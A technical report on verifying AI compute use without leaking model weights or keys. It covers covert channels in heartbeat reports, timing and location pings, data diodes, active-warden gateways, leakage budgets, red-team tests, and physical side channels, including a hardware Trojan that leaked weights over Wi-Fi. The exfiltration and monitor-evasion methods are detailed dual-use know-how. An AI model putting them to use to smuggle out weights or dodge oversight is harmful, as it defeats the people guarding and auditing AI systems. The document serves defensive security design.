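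Giving the sender fewer choices is better. If the site sent one list of failed devices each day, in a fixed order, the sender could no longer choose the minute of each failure, and the leak would fall to about 600 bits. Detailed error codes can stay on site, and a failed device should stay on the list until someone has inspected it, as with a reported fault. Even 600 bits is far too much if the accelerators share a key.

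### Alarms that cannot wait

A daily list would be too slow to warn the verifier that someone was opening a chip's enclosure to steal its signing key. But an alarm that can be sent at any moment brings back the timing channel.

Putting the alarm in the ordinary heartbeat avoids this, and the verifier would still receive it within about two minutes, even with re-timing. If the site reports only once a day, the device could erase its signing key as soon as it detects tampering. The thief gets nothing, and the verifier finds out when the next report is missing. If inspectors need to reach the site within the hour, that is too late, and each device could instead have one unscheduled alarm, which it can't use again until after an inspection. Choosing the minute of a single alarm within a year conveys at most 19 bits.

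### Location checks that need a fast reply

Pinging is harder to combine with re-timing because the delay is the evidence of how far the chip is from the server. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. A reply that waited a minute for its slot would be useless, since light could travel the length of the Earth's circumference more than 400 times in that minute.

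The chip can hide data in how long it takes to reply. If the verifier accepts any reply within a 10-millisecond range and can measure the time to a microsecond, the chip can choose among 10,000 delays, which encodes about 13 bits per ping. One ping per accelerator per day would leak 15 bits per second from the example site. That rate is acceptable for the weights, but a ping every minute would leak 22,000 bits per second.

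A re-timing device could reduce this by holding each reply until the next multiple of 5 milliseconds after the ping arrived. The chip would have at most three release times to choose from, or 1.6 bits, and the verifier's location estimate would be up to 750 kilometres less precise. That may be good enough if location checks are meant to give investigators leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, as the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise described them to Tavenner.

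The verifier doesn't have to trust this device, because a delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. But the verifier should not subtract the expected delay to get a more precise estimate, because a smuggler could then remove the device, reply immediately, and hide the chip up to 750 kilometres farther away. A host near the border of a forbidden country may therefore have to send unpadded replies and limit the leak by agreeing to fewer pings.

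## Using one-way links and inspecting gateways

A location check needs signals to travel in both directions, but a heartbeat only has to travel out. The host can therefore send heartbeats over a data diode, a link that physically carries signals in one direction only. The diode limits what can reach the chips. To limit what leaves, the host must also route every report through an inspecting gateway.

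### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a transceiver at each end, with a laser for sending and a light detector for receiving. In an optical data diode, the sending end has only a laser and the receiving end has only a detector. A software flaw or stolen password can't make data flow backwards, because the receiving end has no laser to send it with.

An optical isolator can add protection by blocking light that travels backwards. It consists of a magnetised crystal between two polarising filters set 45 degrees apart. The crystal turns the polarisation of forward light by 45 degrees, so the light passes through the far filter. It turns the polarisation of returning light another 45 degrees in the same direction, leaving it at right angles to the first filter, which blocks it. Isolators normally protect lasers from reflections.

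An isolator works only at the wavelengths it was made for. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore suggests combining it with a send-only laser and a receive-only detector. The host can also monitor the fibre on both sides of the isolator for light travelling the wrong way, which would reveal a problem.

### Which way the diode points

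A diode that only passes data from the chips to the verifier stops commands and acknowledgements from reaching the chips. A dishonest verifier then can't use the link to trigger a chip to reveal its key, or to make malicious code resend a garbled part of a secret. The code can still add redundancy to what it sends, or start leaking on a preset date.

But an outward diode doesn't limit what information can leave in the reports. A chip can hide 256 bits in an ordinary ECDSA signature, and those bits would pass through the diode unchanged.

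An outward diode also blocks only one way into the site. At a site that serves customers, a trigger could arrive in a prompt or in the details of a connection. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a customer's computer that connects from port 5000 to send a 0 and from port 5001 to send a 1. (A port is a number that identifies one end of a connection.) At 1,000 requests per second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre. An outward diode is therefore most useful at a site that only trains models and has few other incoming connections.

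A diode that only lets data in would protect the host's secrets much better, but no report could leave through it. Military networks can use this kind of diode to copy data from a less secret system to a more secret one, and the NRL Pump passes messages in the same direction.

AI verification might use an inward diode for audits. In Cankaya's draft, the verifier can challenge the host to prove that a record is accurate. The challenge enters a small, isolated computer cluster inside the host's facility through the diode, and the host supplies the record. At least three separate systems examine the record, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. An answer leaves by another link only if all of them agree.

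The verifier's system could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would stop the result from leaving. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults. Even a few leaked bits could matter, because the cluster works directly on model weights and customer data. But the cluster might fill only three server racks, so the host could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

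Nuclear power plants use one-way links. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, issued in 2010, describes a plant network with several security levels. Safety and security systems are in the innermost level, and data may flow only outward from there to the next level. Staff elsewhere can see the readings but can't use the network to send commands to the safety systems.

The main danger for nuclear plants is sabotage, and their temperature readings are seldom worth hiding. The plants' experience with outward diodes is good evidence that they can keep attackers out, but it doesn't address the danger that outgoing readings contain stolen data.

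### Running a link without replies

Most internet connections use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges data and the sender resends anything that gets lost. TCP can't work across a diode because the acknowledgements can't get back to the sender. A common solution is to put a small computer on each side of the diode. The inner one accepts ordinary connections from the chips and sends their data across without waiting for replies. The outer one forwards the data to the verifier over a new connection.

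The inner computer gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send spare copies. If the diode lost one message in a million, the example site would lose 144 heartbeats a day. Sending every heartbeat twice would reduce this to about one every 19 years, if the losses were independent. The inner computer should make the copies itself, so that a chip can't send hidden information by varying the number of copies.

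A one-way link also prevents two computers from exchanging messages to agree on an encryption key, as they normally would. The host and verifier can instead install a key on each side by hand and replace it during inspections, or let the outer computer handle the encryption.

### Proving that a heartbeat is new

On a two-way link, the verifier can send a nonce to rule out replays. On a one-way link it can't, so a dishonest host might record thousands of "OK" heartbeats, tamper with the chip and then play them back. The device needs another way to show that it signed each heartbeat recently.

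A counter is the simplest option. The device adds one to it for every heartbeat, and the verifier rejects any number it has already seen. The counter can't carry hidden data if the host checks that it always rises by exactly one, but the device has to keep the count through power cuts. The counter also doesn't show when the device signed a heartbeat, so a host that could make the device sign 100 heartbeats per second could collect a month's supply in about seven minutes.

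A clock inside the device can prevent this by allowing only one signature a minute. The clock needs its own battery and protection against a host that tries to speed it up, for example by changing its temperature. The clock will also drift, and nobody can correct it through an outward diode. An error of 20 parts per million, typical of a cheap quartz clock, adds up to 1.7 seconds a day, or a full minute in five weeks.

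Drift also makes the time harder for the host to check. If the host accepted any time within a minute of its own, each heartbeat could contain any of three values, enough to leak 2,600 bits per second from the example site. That is more than three times the limit for the weights.

The host can avoid this by prompting each device once a minute and using a counter in place of the time. The device then needs its clock only to refuse prompts that come too soon. The limit must be tight, because a device that accepted prompts 59 seconds apart would let the host save up about 24 spare heartbeats a day.

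A public random beacon, a service that publishes a new, unpredictable number at regular intervals, gives stronger evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. If the device includes the latest number in what it signs, it must have signed the heartbeat after that number came out and before the heartbeat arrived, so the verifier can date the signature to within a few minutes.

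Because the beacon's number has to reach the device, the chips are no longer completely cut off. But the host can fetch the number from the public service, check it and pass on nothing else, so the verifier still has no incoming link of its own. The number can't carry hidden data out because the host knows what it should be. It also doesn't lengthen the heartbeat, since the verifier can add it back before checking the signature.

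A dishonest beacon operator could publish a number that acts as a trigger. Hashing together numbers from several independent beacons would make this much harder, though the last operator to publish could still try many numbers to find one that works. If the beacon failed, every device on the site would be left without a fresh number, so the scheme needs a backup.

For most sites, a counter combined with a beacon is probably the best choice. If the host wants no incoming data, it has to rely on the counter and the device's clock.

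### Gateways that rewrite messages

A device that changes messages to remove hidden data is called an active warden, after the prison warden in Simmons's story. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built one as part of a firewall. Their paper, *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, noted that researchers had discussed the idea for almost twenty years without publishing a working version for networks.

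The warden that Fisk and colleagues describe relies on a principle they call "minimal requisite fidelity". A message has to keep enough of its original form to be useful, but the warden can destroy everything else. For a photograph, the warden might add noise too faint for people to see. Noise would break a network packet, the small block in which computers send data. However, the protocol's specification defines what each field in the packet is for, and the warden can rewrite whatever the specification leaves open. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden could completely eliminate some covert channels in such traffic.

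*IP Normalizations* describes how a program called norm does this for the header, the addressing information at the front of an internet packet. Norm clears several fields, cuts off extra bytes after the packet's stated end and drops packets with impossible lengths. It encrypts the packet's identifier instead of clearing it, because the receiver may need the identifier to reassemble a packet that arrives in pieces. If the encryption key stayed the same, a sender could still signal by repeating an identifier, because it would encrypt to the same value each time.

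A warden can easily miss a field when traffic is varied. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) warns that a fixed set of rules works poorly against senders who change their methods, and proposes selecting rules to suit the traffic. Governance reports avoid most of this difficulty because every heartbeat has the same agreed format, so a gateway can reject anything that differs without having to recognise each method.

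### The path of a packet through the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' 2026 design for a Secure Gateway Device uses an active warden. Their main concern is a host that secretly runs forbidden work and smuggles out the results. The gateway would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world and give the verifier a hash of everything that passed through. The design builds on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues, which also commit the host to a record of its traffic.

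Suppose an AI server sends part of an answer to a customer. The packet takes this path:

1. The server sends the packet to the gateway, usually before another machine nearer the edge of the site encrypts it.
2. The active warden fills the padding with zeros and rewrites other header fields that could hide data. Where a value must be unpredictable, it uses random numbers that the host and verifier have drawn jointly.
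3. The warden stores the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor supplied by the verifier hashes the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets.
5. The packet continues to the customer, and the hash travels to the verifier over a separate fibre.

The processor hashes only the packet contents because the host must be able to reproduce the hash later. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that companies don't usually store packet headers, and that a single missing random value would make the hash impossible to reproduce.

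Rewriting a header is hard because the connection must still work at both ends. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a 32-bit number that the sender picks. Suppose a server starts at 1,000,000 and the warden changes this to 7,500,000. The warden must then add 6,500,000 to the number in every later packet from the server and subtract it from every acknowledgement that comes back. The warden needs about 200 bytes of memory per connection to track such changes.

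When a machine opens a connection, it typically chooses one of 28,232 ports, which can hide about 15 bits, and a starting number, which can hide 32. If each of the example site's 12,500 machines opened a new connection every minute, these two fields could leak about 9,700 bits per second, 12 times the limit for the weights.

### Letting both sides watch the link

The verifier's hash processor poses the greatest risk to the host because it reads the host's traffic and has a direct link to the verifier. The host therefore needs to see everything the processor sends.

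Cankaya and colleagues put a passive optical splitter on that link. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Each output carries a weaker copy of the signal. The splitter has no electronics or software. Both sides can inspect it under a microscope, keep spares, and send any splitter to a laboratory without warning.

The host checks its copy of each hash against one it calculates from the same traffic. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, so the processor can't choose among valid answers. The processor doesn't add a timestamp, because the last digits could hide data. Instead, the host and verifier each record when the hash arrives.

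The processor might still hide data in the timing of its messages or in small changes to the light. To stop this, the hashes pass through a re-timing device that belongs to the host. The device converts the light to an electrical signal, recovers the bits and sends only those bits on, using its own laser at fixed times.

The verifier, in turn, has reason to worry that the re-timing device could alter the hashes. Another splitter after that device therefore sends a copy of the device's output back to the verifier's processor for comparison. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* uses the term "watching the watchers" for this arrangement, in which each side checks the other's equipment.

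Each side relies on its own processors and on optical parts that both can inspect, so no single processor has to be trusted by both. This is a major advantage because, as Cankaya and colleagues explain, no known test gives enough assurance that a highly capable attacker hasn't sabotaged a chip. Researchers have built hidden functions into chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits.

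The host may detect a leak too late to stop it. A SHA-256 hash is as long as a common key, so the dishonest processor could send a key in place of a hash. The host would notice the mismatch, but the verifier would receive the key at about the same time as the host. The re-timing device should therefore hold each hash until the host has checked it, and discard any that don't match. The processor could still signal by causing mismatches, so the host has to limit mismatches too.

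### Estimates and limits of the design

Cankaya and colleagues gave no figure for how much data could be hidden in the order of packets if the gateway didn't set that order. As an illustration, if 1,000 connections each sent one packet per 10-millisecond window, the packets could leave in 1,000! different orders. The choice of order could hide about 8,500 bits per window, or 850,000 bits per second, compared with their estimate of 1,900 bits per second for data hidden in the number of packets.

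Leaks through the AI model's answers are a much bigger problem for their design, and the gateway can't remove them by rewriting headers.

The evidence on speed comes from a simulation and from separate components. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Cankaya and colleagues argue that proper hardware could close this gap. They cite an active warden that ran at 100 gigabits per second on a programmable network switch and could track 200,000 connections. They also cite a Google system in which one ordinary server processed 37 gigabits per second.

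Hashing should be fast enough too. A site with 100,000 GPUs, all serving customers at full speed, would send out an estimated 320 gigabits per second. Twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits per second and would take up 13% of a chip that costs around $4,000. The chip is an FPGA, whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. This makes it harder to sabotage at the factory, because the attacker can't know what the final circuits will be.

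Governance reports need far less speed. The example site's redesigned heartbeats total 1.8 megabits per second, so even the Python simulation was about 22 times faster than necessary. A year of heartbeats would fill about 7 terabytes, while Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of customer traffic would take a host 1.26 million terabytes in the worst case.

Nobody has yet validated the complete design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues call for the full system to be tested and for specialists in computer and physical security to try attacking it. It's also unclear how the processors should raise an alarm when they disagree, since an attacker might block the alarm or use it to leak data.

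The design assumes that data has no other route out of the building. A compromised chip or host might send data by radio waves, through the power lines or even by heating and cooling equipment. The gateway can't detect those signals, so the design also needs shielding and guards. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages that enter the site.

### Adapting the gateway to protect the host

The host is the main suspect in the original design, but when governance reports might leak the host's secrets, the suspect is the accelerator or monitoring device. Much like the verifier's hash processor, it can see secrets and sends messages that the host has to let through. The equipment around the hash link is therefore more useful here than the equipment that handles customer traffic.

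| Part | Purpose in the original design | Use for governance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Header rewriting | Stops the host from hiding results in packet headers | The gateway discards the chips' headers and writes its own |
| Joint random numbers for headers | Stop either side from choosing unpredictable values | The host can choose these values alone |
| Hashing of all traffic | Lets the verifier check records later | Heartbeats don't need it |
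| Splitter on the verifier's link | Shows the host every hash | Shows the host every report |
| Re-timing by the host | Stops the hash processor from signalling | Stops the chips from signalling |
| Splitter after re-timing | Shows the verifier whether the host altered a hash | The chip's signature does this instead |

The signature makes the gateway simpler, because the verifier can detect an altered or missing heartbeat without watching the host's equipment.

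On the example site, a heartbeat could take this path:

1. The accelerator delivers its signed 133-byte heartbeat to the host's gateway.
2. The gateway checks the length, the counter, the firmware hash and the signature. It rejects the message if anything is wrong.
3. The gateway puts the heartbeat in a new packet and waits for that accelerator's fixed slot.
4. The packet leaves through an outward diode.
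5. A splitter beyond the diode sends one copy to the verifier and another to a recorder that belongs to the host.

The recorder is separate from the gateway and has its own clock, so it would show if an intruder who controlled the gateway had shifted the send times or added packets. It can only reveal a leak after it happens, so the gateway should still be as hard to attack as possible. Two gateways in a row would help prevent leaks through message contents, but the last one would still control the timing, so it should be a simple fixed circuit with no software for an intruder to change.

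The gateway can't correct a false status that the host can't check, and it can't get a silent chip to report. The rules for faults and missed heartbeats still have to limit leaks through false statuses and silence.

### Prototypes so far

Several parts of the system already exist. Network taps, which copy traffic, are in commercial use. Frankfurt's stock exchange installed 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because European rules require accurate trading records. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported in July 2026 that two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, had built prototype taps for AI verification. A tap could supply the host's recorder with copied traffic, but it doesn't rewrite the traffic or change its timing.

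Researchers at Rice University built what Cankaya considers the most advanced active warden so far, the programmable switch that Cankaya and colleagues cite. Because the switch's owner can reprogram it, Cankaya thinks a treaty would need something more resistant to tampering, such as a purpose-built FPGA. Nobody had built such a warden when Cankaya wrote the draft, which still lists testing the Secure Gateway Device as open work.

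Installation may take longer to solve than the electronics. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a progress tracker from Amodo that rates several parts of AI verification "not on track", including physical security and ways to assure both sides that the taps are correctly installed.

Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the much faster links between its chips about 0.2–1.5%. A gateway for heartbeats needs only the slower outside link, so the host could build and test one without waiting for the faster hardware.

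## Testing the scheme and deciding whether to accept it

A host that has built a gateway still has to show that it works, and then decide whether the reports may leave the site. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this kind of work in control SC-31 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, requires an organisation to identify the parts of its communications that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and to estimate the highest bandwidth of each channel. Three optional additions are to test some of the channels to see which ones an attacker could use, reduce their bandwidth to a chosen limit, and measure their bandwidth in normal operation.

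None of NIST's standard baselines includes SC-31, not even the one for high-impact systems. A data centre can therefore meet the strictest baseline without anyone having looked for covert channels, so a host that wants this analysis has to request it specifically.

NIST's guidance adds that developers are in the best position to find covert channels, but here the chip's developer is one of the suspects. Gligor's guide, NCSC-TG-030, has a similar gap. It leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could use through privileged software, since such people have easier ways to leak secrets. But the firmware that signs a heartbeat is privileged software, and it is the most likely sender. The host can use the guide's methods, but it can't assume, as the guide does, that whoever controls the privileged software is trusted.

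### From inventory to measurement

The procedure starts with a written inventory of channels, which the host can build with the shared resource matrix. Each entry lists the channel, who can alter it, who can observe it, its worst-case capacity, and the control that limits it. Gligor requires that independent evaluators who apply the same method to the same documents get the same results. A host can test this by having two teams work separately. If one team finds 20 channels, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. The teams have found 23 between them, so at least one is probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same channels.

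Some candidate channels are harmless because the conditions for using them never arise. The inventory should still list them and give the reason, since that reason could stop holding after a firmware update. It should list one-off channels, such as installation identifiers, by their total capacity in bits.

Engineers may calculate a channel's capacity before they add any controls, but Gligor insists that they must measure the remaining capacity to show that a control works.

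The host can test its re-timing device by making an accelerator deliver its heartbeats early or late in a random pattern, then trying to guess the pattern from the times at which they leave the site. If the device works, about half the guesses will be wrong. One day's 1,440 heartbeats are enough to distinguish a 50% error rate from 45%, a gap of nearly four standard deviations. At 45%, the remaining capacity would be about 0.007 bits per heartbeat, or 12 bits per second across the example site, well below the limit of 790 bits per second for the weights. The test clock has to be at least as precise as any clock an attacker might use.

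### A trial with a cooperating sender and receiver

The host should also hire people to try to leak something. It generates a random test secret, perhaps a 1-megabyte file and a 256-bit key, and loads it where the real weights and keys would be. One team plays the sender and writes the malicious code. Another plays the receiver and sees only what the verifier or an eavesdropper on the link would see. The teams can agree on any encoding beforehand and transmit during the quietest hours. The receiver submits the bits it believes it has recovered. Because the secret is random, the chance of guessing 20 bits correctly is about one in a million.

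The teams should begin with the controls switched off. If they can't leak a key through ordinary ECDSA signatures, their failure to leak one through the finished scheme is very weak evidence that the controls work.

Each kind of sender needs its own test: a program running on the chip, the firmware, and an intruder on the server that forwards the reports. A chip designer is unlikely to let a customer replace the chip's firmware with a malicious version, so for the firmware test the host may need a programmable chip to stand in for the accelerator.

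If the receiver recovers more than the inventory allows, the inventory is missing a channel, and the host should find that channel even if the total is still within budget. If the receiver recovers less, the host should keep the calculated figure, because a real attacker may have more skill and several years to work.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires broadly similar tests, at intervals each organisation sets. This preliminary draft is for AI developers that must withstand attacks by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the machines that can read the model weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave them. It also calls for monitoring for hidden messages, but relies on the cap if monitoring fails.

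The cap assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that sites where this isn't true need other controls. The example site, which sends a heartbeat every minute, is one of them.

The draft poses a more basic problem for governance reports because it prohibits any connection between the protected network and outside networks. Taken literally, this would rule out sending heartbeats to a verifier over a network, even through a diode. The host would have to carry reports out on physical media or negotiate an exception.

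Testing continues after the host accepts the scheme. A firmware update, a new chip model or a new question from the verifier can open a channel, so each should trigger new measurements. Between tests, the host can count rejected messages, faults and missed heartbeats for every accelerator and every job.

### Signs of failure, and why their absence proves little

Some findings should stop the reports at once, such as a second valid signature on the same message, a departure time that shifts with the arrival time, or a packet that appears on the independent recorder but not in the gateway's log. Others, such as faults that cluster around one customer's jobs, should be investigated.

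A more thorough test is to change the secret and see whether the reports change. Gligor describes a formal version called noninterference analysis, in which the analyst tries to prove that nothing an observer can see depends on secret data. In 1993 he considered this impractical to do by hand for large systems. A host can try a simpler version by running the same workload twice with different weights and comparing the two sets of heartbeats. Every byte should match except the counter, the jointly drawn nonce and the signature, which the gateway checks separately. This comparison would still miss code that waits for a trigger that doesn't occur during the test.

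This comparison can't work on ordinary ECDSA signatures, since they differ between the two runs even when the device is honest. Statistical tests, which look for differences between the device's signatures and honest ones, don't catch a well-made subliminal channel either. Its encrypted data looks as random as an honest signature, so collecting a million more signatures doesn't help.

Gligor found the same problem in the audit records of shared computers. An auditor can't tell an encrypted leak from noise, and the only patterns that are clearly noise are constant streams of zeros or ones. Even those can mislead an auditor when a sender uses several channels at once, because the sender can disguise its use of one channel as noise on the others.

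Statistical tests are still worth running, since they take little effort and catch careless senders. They might quickly expose a device that used the same random number twice or hid weights without encrypting them. But passing the tests is very weak evidence that a device isn't leaking secrets, so the host has to base its decision mainly on how many different messages the device could have sent.

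### The leakage table

The table combines the earlier calculations for the example site. It starts with the original 200-byte heartbeat, which each accelerator can send at any point within one second, and adds one control at a time. The figures are upper limits that count content, timing and silence together. The third column assumes that a thief has compressed the weights 160-fold.

| Controls in place | Whole site, in bits per second (limit 790) | Time to leak the compressed weights | One accelerator, in bits per day (limit 128) |
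|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 million | 9.5 hours | 1.26 million |
| Unique signatures | 1.03 million | 13 hours | 892,000 |
| + fixed 133-byte format | 14,400 | 40 days | 12,400 |
| + a reported fault stays until someone investigates | 12,750 | 45 days | 11,000 |
| + re-timing | 1,680 | 11 months | 1,450 |
| + a device that misses a report stays silent until someone investigates | 24 | 65 years | 21 |
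| The same controls, with one report a day | 2.3 | 680 years | 2 |
| The same controls, with a report every minute and one unmodified GPU attestation a day | 765 | 2.1 years | 661 |

For the weights, the scheme becomes acceptable only when the last control, the rule about missed reports, is in place. Without it, the site could still leak at twice the limit, even with every signature, field and send time controlled. The order in which the controls are added makes the early ones look less useful than they are. Unique signatures remove less than a third of the original leak, but without them, signatures alone could carry 427,000 bits per second even if every other control were in place.

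A key that belongs to one accelerator and changes every day is also safe after the last control, with 21 of its 256 bits exposed. If the key stayed the same, the number of exposed bits would pass the 128-bit limit in about six days. To leak that much, though, the accelerator would have to report a fault or fall silent almost every day, which the host would notice.

A key shared by all the accelerators fails in every row, because its limit is 128 bits in two years for the whole site and the accelerators could together leak 200,000 bits a day even with one report a day. None of these controls can replace keeping such keys away from the reports.

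The last row shows why the host has to judge the risk to weights and the risk to keys separately. Adding one ordinary GPU attestation a day keeps the site just within its limit for the weights, so a host that checked only that limit would approve the addition, even though each accelerator could then leak two whole keys a day.

The verifier may still refuse a scheme that passes all these tests. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the computation in a training run or the share of chips doing inference, reveal too little to catch hidden AI development, and calls for evidence about individual workloads. An "OK" from every accelerator reveals even less than those totals. If the verifier insists on more information, each added item needs its own row in the table.

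### Certifying equipment between rivals

The host's tests convince the host, but they don't show the verifier that the host hasn't tampered with the monitoring devices. A test by the verifier wouldn't reassure a host that suspects the verifier of building those devices. Nvidia's denial in the H20 dispute had the same weakness, because it came from the party under suspicion.

Both sides have to take less on trust if the maker publishes the device's circuit design and source code, so that each side can have its own experts review them. The firmware should also be reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file, byte for byte. Both sides can then compare that file's hash with the hash of the firmware on the device. Some parts, such as the passive splitters, need no firmware.

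Using equipment from rival makers protects against a hidden function in one product. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on links between a developer's sites. A host with two gateways in series could buy them from two countries unlikely to conspire, but it has much less choice of accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues accept that limited markets may make diversity impossible, and ask for other safeguards in that case.

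None of this shows that the silicon matches the published design. To check that, the two sides can use the random selection proposed for treaty sensors. Suppose a maker delivers 40 monitoring devices. The host picks ten to take away and inspect in private, the verifier picks another ten, and the remaining 20 go into service. The inspected devices are never put into service, because the side that took them could have altered them. If the maker had tampered with five of the 40, the host would have a 78% chance of picking at least one of them.

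MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the formula for large populations. If a fraction *p* of devices contains a flaw and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a compromised one if 1% were compromised, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were. If the designer had put the flaw in every chip, inspecting one would be enough. But inspectors would probably miss a single compromised chip among 100,000, and that one chip would be enough to leak a shared key.

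The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise the flaw. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, checking that the chip keeps the host computer out of its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all three tests and still contain an extra circuit. The researchers also call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. MIRI's survey says intelligence services would probably know what to look for in a full teardown, but is unsure whether the inspector or the attacker would have the advantage. Dismantling ten racks would also destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

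*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion about secure processors, explains another drawback of private inspection. A buyer who tears down some of its own chips doesn't convince anyone else that the rest are clean, because the buyer and the manufacturer might be colluding. The participants did not find a protocol that solves this. Random selection avoids part of the problem, since each side relies only on its own inspection. But if one side announced that it had found a hidden circuit, the other could call this a pretext for leaving the agreement. The two sides would then need spare devices from the same batch to open together.

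*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), examines how an attacker might sabotage a chip at each stage from design to fabrication, and compares the available countermeasures. It also concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. The study suggests that neutral third-party authorities could do the verifying, with ways of sharing data that protect manufacturers' secrets, because the industry is otherwise too opaque for outsiders to check.

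For governance reports, the signing component and the last gateway probably belong in the strictest tier. Both are small and simple enough to examine closely, which is hardly possible for an accelerator with billions of transistors. The gateway can also contain much of the damage from a compromised accelerator, provided the accelerator has no other way to send data out.

### Other ways out of the building

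That condition is hard to meet. MIRI's survey of physical side channels covers radio waves, light, hidden optical fibres, sound in air, metal and cooling water, electrical signals in power cables and pipes, and people carrying storage devices. Some of these channels are fast even without added hardware. In one experiment, researchers used radio emissions from ordinary computer memory to send 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, about 127 times the example site's limit for the weights. In another, software alone sent 1,000 bits per second through a power line by varying the processor's electricity use.

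The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate *C* at which any such signal can carry data:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. The defender can therefore weaken the signal, add noise, or block some frequencies. If the signal uses a range of 1 gigahertz, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal to limit it to 1,000 bits per second.

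MIRI's example design puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks, with filters on the power cables and a break in the cooling water so that sound can't travel along it. Inside, a jammer produces radio noise to drown out any hidden transmitter. The defender knows exactly what the jammer is sending, so the defender's sensors can subtract the noise and still detect the transmitter. Guards and unannounced inspections protect the equipment itself.

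The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or roughly 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The example site has about 174 groups, so its parts would cost $6 million to $26 million, with guards and inspections extra.

MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, not to stop every bit, because the suspect in this survey is the host, which might be smuggling out the results of forbidden AI work. At 5,000 bits per second, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak. A host protecting its own secrets needs a much stricter target. At the same rate, the example site's full weights would take 51 years to leak, but a copy compressed 160-fold would take 116 days, and a key would take a twentieth of a second. If all 174 groups each leaked at that rate to someone outside, the compressed weights would leak in 16 hours.

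The two situations also differ in which side needs to succeed only once. When the host might cheat, inspectors need to catch it only once, so each extra sensor adds to the deterrent. When the host is guarding a secret, the attacker has that advantage.

A channel too slow to leak a model's weights can still leak a key. Low-frequency magnetic signals can pass through a metal enclosure, and one experiment sent 40 bits per second this way over 1.5 metres. MIRI leaves such channels out of its defences because they are so slow. At 40 bits per second, the compressed weights would take 40 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take 6.4 seconds.

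MIRI's conclusions come from three weeks of research. The survey recommends that anyone considering the design first build a prototype and have experts attack it. The cost of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers make most of them to order. Jamming may raise legal problems, though the enclosure would keep most of the noise inside.

### A Trojan that leaked weights by radio

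*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that a hardware Trojan can leak a model's weights from a small wireless device that runs AI models, such as a camera. The Trojan read the weights from memory and hid one byte in each Wi-Fi transmission by slightly altering the fixed pattern that receivers use to detect the start of a message. The device's normal messages were unchanged, and the ordinary receiver made no additional errors. An eavesdropper with a modified receiver could recover the hidden bytes.

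The largest model, at 22 megabytes, took just under two hours to leak at about 3,105 bytes per second. With a strong signal, the stolen copies of all the models were as accurate as the originals after one transmission. With a weaker signal, most were badly damaged, but the eavesdropper could repair them by collecting nine copies of each and taking the majority value for each bit.

The Trojan used only about 1% more logic than the clean transmitter, and Barbaza and colleagues explain why its victim would struggle to find it. Taking the chip apart destroys it, and there is no trusted copy to compare it with. Tests for unusual power use or radio emissions also need a clean chip as a reference. Tracing where the weights flow inside the chip requires design files the victim doesn't have. A neural network trained on known covert channels can recognise this one but would be unreliable against a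 new method.

The experiment was smaller than a real attack on a data centre. The researchers built the transmitter on a programmable radio board, which had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. At the same speed, the example site's full weights would take about ten years to leak, and a copy compressed 160-fold would take about 23 days. A key would leak in a hundredth of a second.

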